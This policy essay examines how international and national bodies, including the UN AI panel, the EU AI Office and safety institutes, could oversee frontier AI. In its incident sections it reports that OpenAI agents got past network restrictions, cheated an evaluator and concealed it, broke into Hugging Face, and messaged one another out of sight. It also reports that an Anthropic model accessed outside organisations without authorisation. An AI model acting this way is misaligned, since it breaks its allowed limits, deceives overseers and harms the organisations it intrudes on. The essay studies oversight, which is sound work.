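Paquin reports in *Was WHO SARS-related Travel Advisory for Toronto Ethical?* that the Toronto advisory cost the area more than 1.1 billion dollars. A Canadian inquiry doubted that it did much good, because telling visitors to stay away doesn't stop infected residents from leaving. But in late May, doctors found a second cluster in a Toronto hospital, where the virus had been spreading unnoticed for weeks. The WHO may therefore have warned travellers clumsily and also been wrong to reassure them.

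In 2009 Chan declared the first emergency under the new regulations, over swine flu. Governments bought large amounts of vaccine, and the flu turned out to be fairly mild. Critics attacked the WHO for keeping the committee's membership secret and suspected drug companies of influencing its decisions, although a later review found no evidence that they had. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen warn of an "emergency trap", in which each use of emergency powers makes the next one easier. Swine flu may have had the opposite effect. Chan waited 138 days to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014, probably in part because of the earlier criticism.

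Alarms can also discourage the reporting they depend on. Under the old regulations, some countries hid outbreaks to avoid economic harm, as Heymann recalled in *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit*. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported a new COVID-19 variant, and within days dozens of countries banned flights from the region, against the WHO's advice. Staff can't promise a government that honest reporting will do it little harm, because other governments decide how to respond.

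Trust matters because an early alarm is worth raising only if governments are likely enough to respond. Suppose an alarm always costs 1 billion dollars in lost trade, and saves 20 billion if the outbreak is serious and governments respond. If they always respond, staff should raise the alarm whenever the chance of a serious outbreak exceeds 5 per cent. But most alarms raised near that threshold would prove unnecessary. If governments then came to respond only one time in four, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent, and staff would have to stay silent about risks between 5 and 20 per cent that they should have announced had governments kept responding.

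A milder warning would do less harm if it turned out to be wrong. In 2015, Stocking's panel recommended a level of alert below a full emergency. Governments considered and rejected an "early action alert" while negotiating the 2024 amendments. Staff can still publish informal warnings, as they did on 5 January 2020, but governments find those easy to ignore.

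## What can the staff of today's AI bodies do?

The staff of today's international AI bodies can help scientists publish quickly, but they can't examine a company's models, declare an emergency or submit a draft rule to governments. The officials who do examine unreleased models work for national governments, notably in Britain and the United States. International staff have probably had the most influence so far by helping to choose the experts.

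### What governments allowed the UN's panel to do

All 193 UN members set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), known as resolution 79/325, gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on non-military AI and publish one report a year, which should be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do.

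The Panel reviews existing research, so it doesn't test models itself, and no company has to answer its questions. Governments settled on a single annual report, but the Panel can add short "thematic briefs" whenever it thinks one is necessary. This is its most useful freedom, since it lets the Panel respond to events. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a much busier schedule, with a report from each working group, an update six months later and special reports on urgent topics.

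The resolution created no posts and no budget for staff. It asks the Secretary-General to arrange support "within existing resources and mandates", using people from across the UN, and encourages governments, companies and foundations to donate. UN employees can't be members of the Panel. Staff also have no formal say over the Global Dialogue, the yearly meeting of up to two days where governments hear the Panel's report. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and draft the summary.

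### Why governments confined the secretariat

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's under-secretary-general for digital and emerging technologies, and his office, ODET, coordinate the Panel's secretariat. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the secretariat's role as "enabling". Staff provide logistics, administration and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". They don't direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings.

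Governments wanted UN staff to handle administration and logistics, and to keep out of decisions about working methods and content. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations article that this was because UN agencies compete for shrinking donations. Some lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at other agencies' expense, or give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments were worried about officials pursuing their own aims, much as principal-agent theory would predict.

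Governments also disagreed about their own role. Developing countries wanted a loose link that would let governments guide the Panel's administration, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text and left the Panel's leaders to write its rules of procedure.

The resolution's vague wording helped the staff a little. Oweke says that member states were unwilling to give the secretariat to ODET and preferred to draw on a working group of many UN agencies. But the resolution left the arrangements to the Secretary-General, and ODET ended up coordinating the work with help from people in other agencies. The phrase "other substantive support" also covers more than the administration and logistics that Oweke says governments had in mind. The forty scientists meet mostly online and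 don't know UN procedure, so they may need to ask for a lot of this support.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) names 21 people in its secretariat, including Gill. Nine are rapporteurs from five other parts of the UN, among them UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Most of the others handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and press. Only three helped draft and edit the Panel's first report. They came from the United Nations University and answered to the Panel on substance, so they resembled the IPCC's support units more than its secretariat.

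### Choosing 40 experts from 2,600 applicants

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel in the autumn of 2025. ODET, the ITU and UNESCO reviewed the applications, Guterres recommended 40 of the applicants, and the General Assembly appointed all 40. At the IPCC, by contrast, scientists elected by governments choose the authors.

This was probably the staff's best chance to affect what the Panel would say. A list with more economists and fewer computer scientists might well have led to a different report. The resolution required the list to balance regions and genders, include developing countries and have no more than two members of any nationality. But with so many applicants, the reviewers could have met these conditions in many ways. Governments could also nominate people. Without the reviewers' rankings, outsiders can't tell how far the final list reflected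 the staff's judgement, Guterres's preferences or governments' nominations.

### American opposition

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. Guterres said that it would let all countries "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity, according to Euronews (2026).

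The Panel still has two members from the United States despite the vote. China also has two, the most the resolution allows for any country. But a government that rejects the Panel's authority is unlikely to ask its companies to help the Panel.

A vote in November 2026 was much closer. In a General Assembly committee, 79 countries supported a resolution on AI governance, 57 opposed it and 47 abstained, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had objected to it. Russia proposed the text, which supports the work of the Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026, in Russian). The two votes were on different questions, so the drop from 117 to 79 doesn't show that support for the Panel fell. European governments may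 have objected to Russia's draft while still wanting the Panel.

The split matters because governments may decide in the UN session that begins in September 2027 whether to keep the Panel, so its staff depend on those governments' goodwill.

### The first report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. It held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, then published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue the following week. The staff organised this in three months, and without them the report would probably have missed the Dialogue.

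The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns mainly that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Panel adds that policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Members broadly agreed with the findings, but none had to endorse every point.

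Secretariat staff are supposed to stay out of the science. At the launch, Guterres spoke briefly and left the co-chairs to present the findings, but Gill said in a United Nations press release that the realities described in the report were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". That overstates what a review of other people's research can do. Gill also runs an office that works on AI policy, so readers may find it hard to separate the Panel's conclusions from his office's aims.

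For this reason, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, called for a clear firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism doesn't come from a longtime opponent. The article also points out that the Panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, yet relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The Panel had little choice, because its members can review only existing research, and companies produce much of what is known about frontier models.

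### The brief on OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported a break-in on 16 July 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI confirmed five days later that its AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves, were responsible. OpenAI had been training and testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks. In August, the Center for AI Safety reported, OpenAI researchers revealed that agents in separate test environments had been leaving each other messages since May.

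Two months after OpenAI disclosed this incident, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered it in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief describes how the agents got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

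The Panel relied on both companies' disclosures, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It had no right to inspect OpenAI's records or question its staff. The Panel would almost certainly have missed anything absent from all the sources it did have. Nuclear inspectors in North Korea could check a declaration against their own plutonium samples, but the Panel had no comparable evidence of its own.

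In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was the neglect of basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. Because its mandate rules out recommendations, it made none, but it reviewed methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power that governments might adapt.

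The brief came out in the Panel's name. The press release quotes Bengio and another member, Qinghua Lu, but names no drafters, so it isn't public how much of the text the secretariat's editors wrote. Two of Gill's press officers handled enquiries. The Panel released an unedited version on 21 September, as world leaders were gathering in New York. Whoever chose that date made ministers more likely to hear about the brief but left less time to check it. Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports anyway.

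In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the choice of case and to the Panel's description of it. They argue that the harmful shortcut was predictable because OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They think the main question is who is liable, and that saying agents "willingly took the risk" shifts blame from the company to the software.

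This disagreement matters because a minister who sees a failure of control will probably fund research and testing, while one who sees negligence may change the law on damages. But both descriptions can be true, since a negligent company can also have built a system it doesn't know how to control. The Panel discussed civil liability but gave far more space to the agents' behaviour.

### Did any government act on the brief?

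No government action can clearly be traced to the brief. Much of the early reaction came before it, including questions from the US Congress, an industry pledge and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence". These were responses to the incident and to what the companies had disclosed.

The published brief can't have prompted the call by Stubb, Støre and other leaders for control of frontier AI. The recent cases mentioned in the call closely fit what happened at Hugging Face, but the leaders published the call on the same day as the brief, and 22 of them had to agree on the text beforehand. Panel members may have advised some of them privately.

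Later events are harder to judge. Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the brief came out. In November, Guterres called for incident reporting, which was among the practices the Panel had reviewed. But the leaders had also asked for it in their September call, so Guterres could have got the idea from them or from one of many earlier proposals.

The brief may still have helped governments without their own AI experts. A diplomat from a small country could now cite a UN document about the incident instead of OpenAI's account of its own mistake. If that changes a vote in 2027, METR, which investigated the incident, and the scientists who explained it will deserve much of the credit.

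### Money and conflicts of interest

The Panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the founder of eBay finances. The General Assembly had asked for donations to be made public. The Panel's report names the donors, but Tucker and colleagues point out that it doesn't give the amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the Panel could continue its work if it lost a donor.

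The Panel faced a more serious allegation on 25 September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that it had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it assesses. The article was headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*.

Panel members can acknowledge conflicts of interest without admitting bias. The panel's founders expected some conflicts, since the founding resolution requires candidates to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests and members to keep their disclosures up to date. Oweke counted four members whose main job was at a large American technology company. A panel with no such ties would have to exclude many of the people who know the systems best.

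Readers need to know which interests each member has, but as of July the Panel had published no individual declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while an IPCC committee reviews them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a standing committee that can exclude members from work on particular subjects. They see no evidence that donors or companies have captured the Panel. But if the allegations lead governments to distrust it, its staff will find it harder to get them to consider anything it publishes.

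### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is an older assessment with a smaller membership and a different funder. Governments agreed to support this scientific review of advanced AI at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. The first full report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominate experts to advise the writers. The United States backed the first report but not the second.

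Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a government ministry, hosts the secretariat, which the British government pays for. Some of the secretariat's staff work at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Outside researchers write the chapters, and they and Bengio make the final decisions on the content. Reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies comment on drafts but can't require changes.

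This arrangement avoids the UN's rivalries and slow hiring, and the writers have produced reports regularly. But it also leaves the secretariat dependent on one government. If a British minister lost interest, the funding could end without a vote by member states. Nothing suggests that British officials have altered a finding, but the Chinese or Kenyan government has less reason to regard the secretariat as its own.

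### National institutes, summits and the OECD

Several governments have AI safety or security institutes that test models. Britain's has a budget of about £66 million a year and more technical staff than most governments could assemble. Under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the British and American institutes have had access to models before release, which the UN Panel lacks. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies.

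The institutes formed an international network in 2024, whose members include Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU's AI Office. The network has no permanent staff, and Britain coordinates it. Members have run joint exercises to compare their testing methods, the first on a Meta model that anyone could download. The testers are civil servants working for their own governments. If a British tester's finding delays a release, the influence belongs to a national official, and it doesn't show what an international secretariat could do.

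Governments have also redirected this work easily. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network also took a new name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

The AI summits have even less continuity, because each host's officials organise the meeting and then return to other work. Britain devoted the first summit to the safety of frontier AI. At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks before the next summit. France, hosting in Paris in 2025, put more emphasis on investment and public benefits, and India did something similar in 2026. No permanent office was responsible for checking whether the companies had kept their promises.

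In a 2025 memo on the future of the AI summits, Lucia Velasco and colleagues compared several forms of secretariat and ways of choosing hosts and setting the agenda. They wanted to keep the summits focused on advanced AI. A small permanent staff could have kept a public list of which companies had published their plans. It is much less likely that the staff could have stopped France or India from choosing a different theme, since a host pays for the meeting and wants it to serve its own priorities.

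The OECD, by contrast, has permanent staff. In 2024 it merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI to form a partnership of 44 countries. The staff who serve it have few formal powers but can publish quickly. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, and classifies it as disruption of critical infrastructure.

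Staff who decide what counts as an "incident" can affect how governments see a problem, as Barnett and Finnemore argue. But an AI system wrote this entry, which carries a notice that it shouldn't be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members. The notice lets the OECD publish on the same day without asking 44 governments, but it also gives every government a reason to ignore the entry.

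### How the five arrangements compare

The table shows what the staff of each body, or the experts they serve, can do.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Access to unreleased models | Right to publish | Power to start an inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | 21 named in July 2026; share of their time not public | Existing UN resources and four donors; amounts not public | None | Panel members, without UN approval | Members can choose a topic but can't demand information |
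| International AI Safety Report | Secretariat in Britain and at Mila; outside writers | Britain pays; total not public | None of its own | Chair and writers | They can choose topics but can't demand information |
| Institutes' network | No joint staff; Britain coordinates | Each government funds its own institute; joint spending not public | Some national institutes, mostly by agreement with companies | Each institute, or several by agreement | Each institute, usually with the company's consent |
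| AI summits | None permanent; the host's officials | Host government; full costs not public | None | Governments agree on a declaration | None |
| OECD partnership | OECD staff; number working on AI not public | Mixed OECD and voluntary funds; split not public | None | Staff run the incident monitor, but many reports need members' approval | Staff can record public incidents but can't investigate them |

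The bodies with the broadest membership have no access to unreleased models, and the institutes that have access belong to single governments or, in Europe's case, to the EU. None of the five has staff who could examine an American model on Brazil's behalf and report their findings to Brazil.

### The scientists' influence and the staff's

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and led one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for AI developers. On 20 February 2026 he warned of a major new risk, the rapid rise of AI agents that can work for long periods and gain access to passwords and the internet, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). The Panel discussed agents at length in July and made them the subject of its brief in September. Two secretariats, one mainly British and the other from the UN, supported this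 work, so the emphasis on agents seems to have come from the scientists rather than the staff.

Another explanation is that agents had become more dangerous and any competent panel would have noticed. But Tucker and colleagues found that the July report's priorities matched the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. Ressa, known for her work against disinformation, may also have influenced the report, since one of its eight main findings is that AI can erode "the shared reality".

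The July report would probably have changed very little if equally competent people had replaced the entire UN secretariat. Replacing Bengio and Ressa might have changed its emphasis and the subject of the first brief, and would certainly have reduced press attention. UN staff mattered most in selecting members, because they helped to decide which scientists would have this influence. But Bengio has won computing's highest award and would have been on almost anyone's list. The reviewers' judgement mattered more for the less famous members, whose effect on the text is much harder to see.

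## Could international staff get the access and skill that frontier AI demands?

An international body could probably hire or borrow enough skilled people to check much about frontier AI, although they would usually know less than the developers. Access would be harder to get, because most of the chips and nearly all the leading companies are in the United States and China, which staff could enter only with those governments' consent. The nearest existing case is the EU's AI Office, whose staff act for a union of 27 countries and can legally demand a company's documents and test its models. By early December 2026, the Office had used these powers only to demand information.

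### Four kinds of evidence

An AI agency could check what companies own, what they write down, what their models do in tests, and what went wrong.

| Check | Access staff would need | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips and data centres | Site visits, sales records and electricity data | The most computing an owner could have used | What the chips ran, and what the resulting model can do |
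| Company documents | A legal right to demand them, and a way to keep them secret | Whether a company followed its own procedures | Anything the company never tested or never wrote down |
| Tests before release | The model, ideally without its safeguards, and computing to run it | That a model can do something dangerous | Whether it has abilities that the tests didn't bring out |
| Investigation of an incident | The developer's logs and employees, and the victim's records | What a model did and which safeguards failed | Incidents that nobody noticed |

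Chips are the easiest of these to count. The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model depends on how many chips a company uses and how long they run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so reaching the threshold takes about 7 million hours of chip time, or about a month on 10,000 chips.

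Inspectors could count chips on a visit and compare the number with the makers' sales records. They could also check electricity use, since 100,000 H100s and their cooling draw around 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city.

The chip count gives only an upper limit on how much training a company could have done. In a month, those 100,000 chips could cross the EU's threshold ten times or just answer customers' questions, and a visitor to the building would see little difference. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) favours chips that can attest to what they have run, which would let inspectors check a company's account of its computing. Gomes acknowledges that older chips and the number of chips in use would make this difficult.

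Owners can also hide chips. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, enough to reach the EU's threshold in two months. A secret programme of this size wouldn't match the leading developers, who now use far more, but it could train a model about as large as the frontier models of 2023.

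The count leaves out small changes to existing models. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten specially designed examples, for less than 20 cents, a change too small for a data centre inspector to notice.

### Reading, testing and investigating

Company documents cost the least to check, and the EU relies on them heavily. The Future Society and other groups say in an open letter that the most demanding duties in the EU's rules for frontier AI depend on companies' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report about their computing and test results.

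An honest document can still leave out what matters most. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. International staff could do this work without a laboratory. If they chose a set of questions and put it to every company, governments would have comparable answers for the first time.

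When a tester stops can determine the result. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous cyberattack once in every 500 attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while one who makes 2,000 has a 98 per cent chance. Both could truthfully report that they had tested the model for cyberattacks. The second tester needs funding for twenty times as much computing.

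Testers also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Through an ordinary chat window, they mostly learn whether the model refuses a request, not whether it could carry it out, and other people may find ways to remove the refusals. Testers need time, too, to find the instructions and tools that get the most out of the model. If the company changes those tools after the test, its product may be more capable than the one they tested. Tests are also less informative when models can detect them.

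Investigating an incident avoids some of these problems, because the model has already acted in the real world. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software. OpenAI later said in its report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

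A company that investigates itself can admit one mistake and leave out another. In this case, Hugging Face had its own records, so investigators with access to both companies could compare the two accounts, much as nuclear inspectors compare a declaration with a sample. When a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems, no outside victim has records to check against the developer's, and outsiders may never hear of it.

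### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Politicians who want an AI agency often mention the nuclear inspectorate. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, objects that inspectors must be as capable as the inspected to verify capabilities, but not to do physical verification. For example, an inspector can measure plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb. To judge what a frontier model can do, staff might need expertise and computing power comparable to the developer's.

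This seems too strong for some abilities and about right for others. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, a tester can set up a practice network and watch. If the model gets in, that is obvious even to a tester who couldn't have done it. But if a model suggests how to make a virus more infectious, only an experienced virologist can judge whether the idea would work, and nobody can safely test it. Staff may also get worse results from a model than its developer does, and so underestimate its abilities. An agency with weak testers would therefore tend to miss real dangers more often than it reported false ones.

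Rost offers the broader argument as a set of hypotheses based on one analyst's ratings of six cases. One of those cases, the US Food and Drug Administration, counts against a strict reading of the argument. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, and Rost finds that its reviewers can still assess most of them. These are narrow systems, such as programs that read X-rays, and the agency had not authorised any device that uses generative AI.

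Counting computing hardware is much closer to nuclear accounting. Advanced chips are expensive physical objects that few companies can make, and a large number of them needs a large building and a lot of power. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. Staff could therefore cover most of the world's capacity by inspecting two countries, but would miss a large part if either refused.

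But the chips don't become part of the model the way plutonium becomes part of a bomb. The same chips can train one model this month and another the next. A finished model fits on a few hard drives, and a thief can copy it without anything going missing from the accounts. Hardware inspectors could therefore tell governments who can train a frontier model and roughly how large it could be, but not who already has a copy of one or what it can do. That would still help the agency know which companies to test.

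### Who learns first

Companies learn about dangerous abilities before anyone else, because they run the first tests. The US government often comes next.

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't mention telling any other government. The US government had referred to the discoveries publicly three days earlier. The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates, so the public can't work out how long US officials had known.

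Some of this secrecy is sensible. People who learned the method might be able to attack systems that still use the old cryptography, and an agency with staff from dozens of countries would have many possible sources of leaks. The companies also said that the findings were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards. But international staff could have helped without knowing the method. If they had known a month earlier that some widely used cryptography was weak, they could have urged banks in Kenya or Chile to start replacing it. Their influence would have been to give those banks an extra month, which matters because even companies with far more engineers don't expect to finish switching until the first half of 2027.

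The United States also has an arrangement for seeing models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days in advance, according to an October article in the legal publication Lawfare. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare argued that this amounted to a licensing system in practice.

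An American official can therefore learn about a danger and act on it before most other governments know that the model exists. Britain's institute depends on companies' consent for early access, and Rost notes that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses. Staff of an AI agency can't put a danger on the agenda if they learn of it only when the press does, and they would be in a worse position than the British unless members gave them a right to early access or the United States promised to share what it learned.

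### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, so its officials answer to the Commission rather than to any one member state. Under the AI Act, the Office can demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93), according to Martino Lena. To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access to it through a programming interface or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with yearly sales of 50 billion euros could be fined up to 1.5 billion.

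These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

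The Office then turned to the summer's incidents, which included OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Uuk reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

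On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. More than four months had passed since OpenAI admitted responsibility.

So far the Office has shown that staff with legal powers can demand more than a company chooses to send. Outsiders can't tell whether the formal replies added anything to the voluntary documents, and there is no public sign yet that the requests have changed a model or delayed a release.

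The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, and some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The exemption was presumably meant to protect research that couldn't hurt anyone outside the laboratory, but the summer's break-ins suggest that testing can cause such harm. An AI agency with the same exemption might have no right to investigate the incidents that prompted world leaders to ask for one.

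The unit responsible for this work is small. It had 36 people in July, according to Stan, and about 40 in late September, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, has complained that enforcement of the Act falls short of what he would like.

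Each IAEA inspector has about four nuclear sites to cover. But perhaps only a dozen companies develop models near the frontier, so a body with forty officials would have about three for each company. Three officials might be able to read a company's documents and ask good follow-up questions, but they could hardly test every important model as well, particularly when developers release several a year.

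A global agency couldn't simply copy the Office. Companies answer the Office's requests because they want to sell to some 450 million people and because EU law makes a fine enforceable. International staff would have no market from which to bar a company. Unless the agency's members wrote the same duties into their national laws, a company could ignore a request and wait to see whether any government objected.

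### Pay and recruitment

Technical staff would earn far less at an AI agency than at an AI company. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic advertised many research jobs at roughly 300,000 to 500,000 dollars a year, not counting shares that could be worth more than the salary. Britain's AI Security Institute offered its technical staff about 65,000 to 145,000 pounds. A mid-career UN professional in New York or Geneva took home around 150,000 dollars, including a cost-of-living supplement, and usually paid no income tax on it.

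UN pay therefore compares better with the British institute's than the headline figures suggest. A British tester at the top of the range took home about 89,000 pounds (roughly 120,000 dollars) after tax and national insurance, less than the UN professional. Yet the institute has recruited well. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

People who accept a large pay cut usually want something else from the job, and the institute can offer early access to unreleased models and the computing power to study them. The UN can offer neither at present. Matching the companies' pay would be very expensive and might not help much if the new staff had nothing to test. If the agency got access first, it could probably recruit good people at close to existing UN rates, though rarely the most sought-after ones.

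UN hiring rules would also make it harder to recruit skilled testers. Recruitment often takes many months, and the UN Charter asks for staff from as wide a geographical range as possible. Such a range helps make findings acceptable to more governments, but most people with experience of testing frontier models come from a few countries. An agency that wanted testers from Nigeria or Indonesia might have to train many of them itself, and companies could then hire them away.

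### Borrowing people and tools

Secondment would be the quickest way to fill the gap. National institutes could lend testers who had already worked on unreleased models, although their governments might forbid them to share what they had seen. Companies could lend engineers who knew even more, but these engineers would be judging an employer they expected to return to. So they would be more useful for designing test methods than for deciding whether their employer's model had passed.

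Contractors have fewer divided loyalties, but few organisations do this work. METR, which helped to investigate the OpenAI incident, and a few similar organisations also test models with the developers' cooperation. A contractor that needs a company's goodwill for its next project has some reason to be lenient in the current one. Staff could reduce this problem by paying the contractors themselves and securing access by law, as the EU can. They would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad report.

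In shared testing, national institutes would run the tests, and international staff would help design them, observe them and report the results. A company would only have to admit testers it already dealt with, and Brazil would get a finding that no single government had controlled. But staff would see only what the hosts allowed, and the arrangement would depend on continued goodwill. Rost reports that the United States has already withdrawn from commitments to joint testing.

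AI tools could save a small staff a lot of work. A model can read thousands of pages of logs, find contradictions between two documents and make the 2,000 attempts that a careful test requires. Britain's institute has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so a new agency wouldn't have to build everything itself. But the best models come from the companies under inspection. Staff who used one could reveal to those companies what they were looking for, and the model might share the blind spots of the one they were testing. They could instead run a downloadable model on their own computers, though it would probably be less capable.

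Some useful evidence takes little technical skill to gather. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for firms that build on other companies' models. An engineer who reports that managers ignored a failed test can give staff information that months of their own testing might not produce. An international agency could open a whistleblower channel cheaply, but the engineer would need legal protection at home, which only a national government can provide.

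Hungary has proposed much closer access, with EU safety teams working inside the companies that develop frontier models, according to Martino Lena. Resident staff would hear about problems earlier and learn the methods by watching people use them. They might also adopt their hosts' views, so an agency would have to rotate them. Placing staff in an American company would require the company's consent or a US law, and the US government might reasonably ask what officials working for forty countries would do with what they learned.

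## Which design features would make the staff matter?

An AI agency's staff would gain the most influence from early access to evidence, as long as they could also publish what they found and get governments to meet about it. Most other design features protect these powers from governments that come to regret granting them. Every feature has a drawback, often that it makes a powerful state less willing to join.

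### Starting an inquiry

Staff with a right of inquiry can investigate a company or an incident, and put it on the board's agenda, without waiting for a government to ask. Governments often have reasons not to ask. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. No member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) used data on 33 arms control treaties and argue that the right to demand inspections goes unused when the suspect has a powerful protector. They propose that unusual readings from data centres should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

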